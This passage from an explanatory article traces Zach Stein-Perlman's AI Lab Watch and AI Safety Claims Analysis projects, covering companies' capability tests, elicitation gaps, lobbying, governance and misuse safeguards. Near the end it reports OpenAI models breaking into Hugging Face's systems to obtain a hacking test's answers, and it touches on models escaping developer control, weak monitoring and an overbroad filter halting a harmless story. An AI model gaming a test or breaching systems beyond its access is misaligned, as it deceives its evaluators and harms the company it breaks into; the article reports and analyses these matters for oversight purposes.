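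The first version of Stein-Perlman's post left out some outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and he corrected it after Mary Phuong, a DeepMind researcher, pointed out the omission. The correction hardly changed his argument, because Google had also limited these testers' access and had not let them fine-tune the model. One reader had asked someone at a lab about outside testers and was told they were very slow and much worse than the lab at bringing out models' abilities. That may have been true, but outsiders are at a disadvantage if they get less access, and a company's own testers cannot give the public an independent check.

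Access improved in places. xAI's original model card for Grok 4, published in August 2025, described tests by the British institute on a version without safeguards, the kind of access Stein-Perlman had wanted. Within two days xAI removed the institute's name without explanation. Outside testing was still not routine in 2026, when *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposed that companies submit models to an independent auditor at least a week before release.

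### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The missing evidence about Anthropic's trust was a legal document. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who can choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trust is meant to keep the company to its mission when that conflicts with profit.

Stein-Perlman could not tell how much power the trustees had. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he pointed out that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not said how large it had to be. One of his sources was *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised the company on the arrangement and described this power as a failsafe. If a few big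 investors such as Amazon and Google could reach the threshold together, the trustees might avoid upsetting them even if the power was never used. He suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details secret because they would look bad.

Much of the discussion was about the word "powerless". One commenter would use it only if investors could easily overrule the trust, for example by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Stein-Perlman thought "maybe powerless" was fair for a body that investors could abolish if it defied them. These were different tests, but knowing the threshold investors had to meet would have largely settled both.

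Another reader suggested instead that the trust might be strong, and that Anthropic kept its terms secret to avoid reminding investors of the recent chaos on OpenAI's board. Someone else replied that the major investors presumably knew the terms already. A commenter also helped explain a clause that Stein-Perlman had admitted he did not understand, which let the company and some stockholders enforce the trust. A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees ignore that purpose, so somebody else needs the right to do it.

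Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. The investors' power over the trust was still an issue two years later, in June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially to go public and Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

### Lobbying and integrity

Hendrycks had wanted the scorecard to cover lobbying, and in June 2024 Stein-Perlman made a separate page about it. He summarised it in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), and the positions of four companies in the table below come from that summary. Federal preemption would stop American states from making their own AI laws.

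| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neutral on the final version | Supported | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | No position listed | Supported, with light federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |

Even a published letter can be hard to classify. Anthropic told California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. Many people took the letter as support. Stein-Perlman thought they had read too much into it, because someone who considers a bill only slightly better than nothing may reasonably prefer to wait for a better one. The governor vetoed SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator who wrote SB 1047 (MultiState, 2025).

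Stein-Perlman used only public information, but he had the impression that companies opposed regulation even more in private. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lobbied against the relevant part of the EU's AI Act, apparently without opposing it publicly. In July 2026 The Information (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had taken opposite sides on both SB 53 and preemption, were now quietly working together in Washington as the Trump administration prepared its own framework.

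He announced the integrity page in July 2024, in *New page*. He had already collected reports about OpenAI's exit agreements, which, he recorded in May, barred former employees from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Such terms also conceal other misconduct, because they silence the people most likely to know about it. Some of Kahn's sources on the computing pledge would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing their shares. Altman said he had not known about the provision that let OpenAI take back former employees' shares, and that the company had never used it.

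A commenter was pleasantly surprised by how short the section on Google DeepMind was and asked how much to read into it. Stein-Perlman replied that it meant a little, but he gave caveats. He lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the people around him heard more about Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also made more public statements and commitments than other companies, which he thought was good but gave them more chances to be caught out. He knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety then.

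He originally wanted the page to compare the companies' integrity, but gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgements, especially those he could justify to others. He still gave DeepMind a little credit because, as far as he knew, it had mostly avoided being caught lying, breaking promises or "being shady".

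## AI Safety Claims Analysis, and the end of work on AI Lab Watch

In late May 2025, around the time he rebuilt the scorecard, Stein-Perlman announced a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis. The site, still in beta, covered only the reports in which companies describe their tests for dangerous capabilities and conclude that a model is safe enough to release. Companies could earn points on the scorecard for running such tests, but on the new site he checked whether the results supported their conclusions. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was doing this. He had hoped AI Lab Watch would get public attention, but he did not start the new site with that hope. In a newsletter post that July, *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he called it mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals.

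### From a test score to a safety claim

To make a safety claim of this kind, a company gives the model tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments or breaking into a practice computer network, and records its score. The company then has to show that the score reflects what the model can really do, which depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability by giving it tools, prompting it well and letting it try more than once. The company also has to set a threshold and explain why a model that scores below it could not, for example, seriously help someone make a biological weapon. A low score supports the conclusion that the model is safe only if the company does both.

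Stein-Perlman thought that companies mostly published their test scores and conclusions without explaining how the scores supported the conclusions. In April 2025 OpenAI released its o3 model and wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, meaning that it thought they could not do so yet. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was close to its limit, and it matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the others. Stein-Perlman wrote that these results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. He later added that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties.

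OpenAI may still have been right, because a novice who gets excellent answers might fail at the laboratory work. But OpenAI did not make that argument or say what results would have changed its mind.

With Anthropic, the main problem was elicitation. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Part of its evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, on which 100% corresponds very roughly to an expert human. On a subset of these tasks, Anthropic measured 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for the earlier 3.6. METR had previously got 3.6 to score 51%. That is 30 points higher than Anthropic's result for the same model, and ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

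Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure, and that it aimed to reduce the differences in a future release. Stein-Perlman called this disappointing. He wanted Anthropic to discuss METR's result and say how much of the gap came from worse elicitation and how much from scoring choices. He also admitted that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. The comparison therefore does not prove that Anthropic tested badly, but it does make the 24% hard to interpret. If METR's methods had added 30 points to the newer model too, it would have scored 54%, and Anthropic had given no threshold except the human baseline for judging either score.

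A company can also change a score by changing how many attempts it counts. Anthropic had once planned to pass a model on a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, on the grounds that somebody could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate quite easily. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it counted only one try on a well-known set of software tasks. If each try is independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has this chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

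1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The same model could thus score 10% under one rule and 65% under the other. In one real case, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman preferred allowing several attempts because users can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. He noted that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed. Allowing only one attempt seems better when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

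His most extreme case was an older one, in which Meta ran its own hacking tests, got low scores, and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of its tests, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method. Stein-Perlman did not think Meta's model was dangerous. Meta's conclusion was true, but the same reasoning would also have led it to clear a dangerous model.

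Thresholds could also change without explanation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that its models had become too good at one biology test for the test to rule anything out. For Claude 4, it said the models were below the threshold on that test and did not mention its earlier view.

### Did the criticism hold up?

In a longer post on 9 June 2025, Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. He also wanted better elicitation and some form of hard accountability, but conceded that these would be harder.

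Other researchers found similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, based on consultation with 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. It would have companies state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which safeguards were active during testing, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. The paper accepts some secrecy, because certain details could help people misuse a model. It suggests giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which could then add its own statement to the report. The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold test questions than to withhold the score that would count as dangerous.

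The companies' general policies had much the same weakness as their reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them.

A commenter on LessWrong raised a more basic objection after Stein-Perlman criticised xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 apparently without testing it for dangerous capabilities. The commenter replied that current models were all safe, and that nothing a current company could plausibly do would make a model safe if it were much smarter than people. The commenter therefore thought a company's lobbying mattered far more than its tests, and that some test reports were closer to propaganda. Stein-Perlman was also pessimistic about the tests but thought they revealed something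 about the company. If a company misread the evidence about a harmless model, or didn't explain why its best model was safe, it might do the same with a dangerous one.

This is a reasonable defence of reading the reports, but it makes the site's subject less important than it first seems. Stein-Perlman had written in June that he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much in practice. He thought the results might help governments, though he did not really see how.

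### When companies began to rely on safeguards

Meanwhile, companies were giving up the claim he was criticising. Anthropic said in May that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI said the same of ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. Stein-Perlman discussed the change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). A company can argue that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. Safeguards are load-bearing when the company's argument depends on them.

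OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model that can research topics online, operate a web browser and run programs. In a statement quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was adding the safeguards out of caution. This meant OpenAI was no longer ruling out that its model was dangerous.

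This required a different kind of evidence. To show that a model lacks a capability, a company needs a good test. If the model might have the capability, the company has to keep the wrong people from using it. Those people could trick the model through the company's own service, or steal its weights and run it without safeguards such as output filters. Outsiders can try to get past the filters, but they cannot easily check how well a company protects its weights, and the company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail.

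OpenAI reported that its safety training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one misuse test set and 97% on another, and that a separate monitor caught 84% on a third. Suppose the training fails on 12% of dangerous requests, the monitor misses 16%, and their failures are independent. About 1.9% of requests would then get past both, and somebody who tried 50 different requests would have about a 62% chance of at least one success. Real failures are probably not independent, since a request that gets past the training may also be more likely to get past the monitor, and one useful answer is far from enough to make a weapon. OpenAI also planned to fix weaknesses quickly and ban offenders. Stein-Perlman thought that banned users could just open more accounts, and that the weakest assumption was that nobody would find a way to get past the safeguards repeatedly.

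The table below summarises how he judged the four companies in August 2025. SL2 and SL3 are steps on a five-level security scale. He thought that current models needed SL3, which should keep out criminal hackers, and that stopping state hackers would take SL5.

| Company | Evidence that safeguards prevented misuse | Claim about stolen weights | His view of that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Decent, with a reasonable plan | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals | Adequate if true, but the standard excluded many insiders |
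| OpenAI | Decent, with a reasonable plan | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | No detail; his guess was slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost none published | Had reached SL2 | Credible, but too weak |
| xAI | Mentioned "filters" without explaining them | Safe from motivated thieves not backed by a state | Very implausible |

Just before Anthropic had to meet the standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude insiders who could get access to the systems that process its model weights. Stein-Perlman objected that outside hackers can often take over an insider's account, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. He presumed that Anthropic could not have met the old version. That is an inference about motive, though the timing looks bad for Anthropic.

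He also found that Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, but said xAI might have kept its filters narrow on purpose. Broad filters can block harmless conversations. One reader reported that Claude Opus stopped mid-sentence while discussing how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and suspected that the story's genetically engineered catgirls had triggered the biology filter.

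Stein-Perlman considered misuse through a company's own service a relatively small problem. He worried more about states stealing the weights of future models and about models escaping their developers' control. These problems were also much harder, so a company struggling to keep out criminals in 2025 was not on track to solve them. He put a small new scorecard on AI Safety Claims Analysis to go with the August post. By then, parts of the site were out of date because he had not updated them for GPT-5 or the latest news about xAI.

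### The end of maintenance

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch and might return to it or hand it over. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, the last newsletter issue that Reletter lists, contained nothing about stopping, and he does not seem to have explained the decision publicly since. Any explanation is a guess, but his doubts about whether companies' test results changed anything may have contributed, as may the workload. Four companies had published new safety claims in about three months, and he was reading them largely by himself.

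Nobody appears to have taken over AI Lab Watch or announced what will happen to AI Safety Claims Analysis.

On his LessWrong profile, Stein-Perlman now describes his work as prioritisation research for longtermist philanthropy, which means working out where donations would do most for the long-term future. In a note on donations at the end of 2025, he named Alex Bores's campaign for Congress as his favourite opportunity and also recommended METR and The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. He still comments on AI companies, and in July 2026 he wrote about an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability.

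### The AI Safety Index

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, he predicted that a better-placed ratings project would appear. One did seven months later, in December, when the Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index, with independent experts assigning the grades. The institute published a second edition in July 2025. Perrigo (2025) covered it for *TIME* together with a new study by SaferAI, and reported that the leading companies had "unacceptable" levels of risk management. Another edition followed in July 2026, ten months after Stein-Perlman stopped.

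The Index kept more of the focus on existential risk than he had expected of a popular version. The July 2025 edition had 33 indicators in six domains, including one domain on current harms and one on existential safety. An organisation could evidently reach a larger public without dropping the subject he cared about most. But the institute had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, so a company that disliked its grade could dismiss the institute as a campaigner more easily than it could dismiss a neutral standards body.

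It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute used Stein-Perlman's work. Its *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) covers much of the same material as his page on policy advocacy, but for Google DeepMind's opposition to SB 1047 it cites a document on DocumentCloud and the Carnegie Endowment. Anyone collecting the same public letters and news stories would produce a similar list, so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing.

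### Who used AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch has a few documented uses by others. Journalists at The Information credited it with noticing that xAI had broken its own safety policy. An index of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* lists mentions of AI Lab Watch in March and December 2025. The March mention was for Stein-Perlman's argument that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. The SaferAI researchers listed AI Lab Watch, the AI Safety Index and their own earlier ratings among the projects that had scored companies' safety frameworks. They also argued that public ratings can push companies to improve, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

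None of this shows that a company changed a practice because of AI Lab Watch. People at Anthropic and DeepMind answered some of Stein-Perlman's criticism, but a company that later does what a critic asked, as Anthropic did with its bug bounty, may have been planning to do it anyway. The xAI case is the clearest evidence that the project brought a fact to a wider audience.

Stein-Perlman worked from public documents, so he could not judge what companies kept to themselves. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR had access to unpublished material for this review. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's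 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
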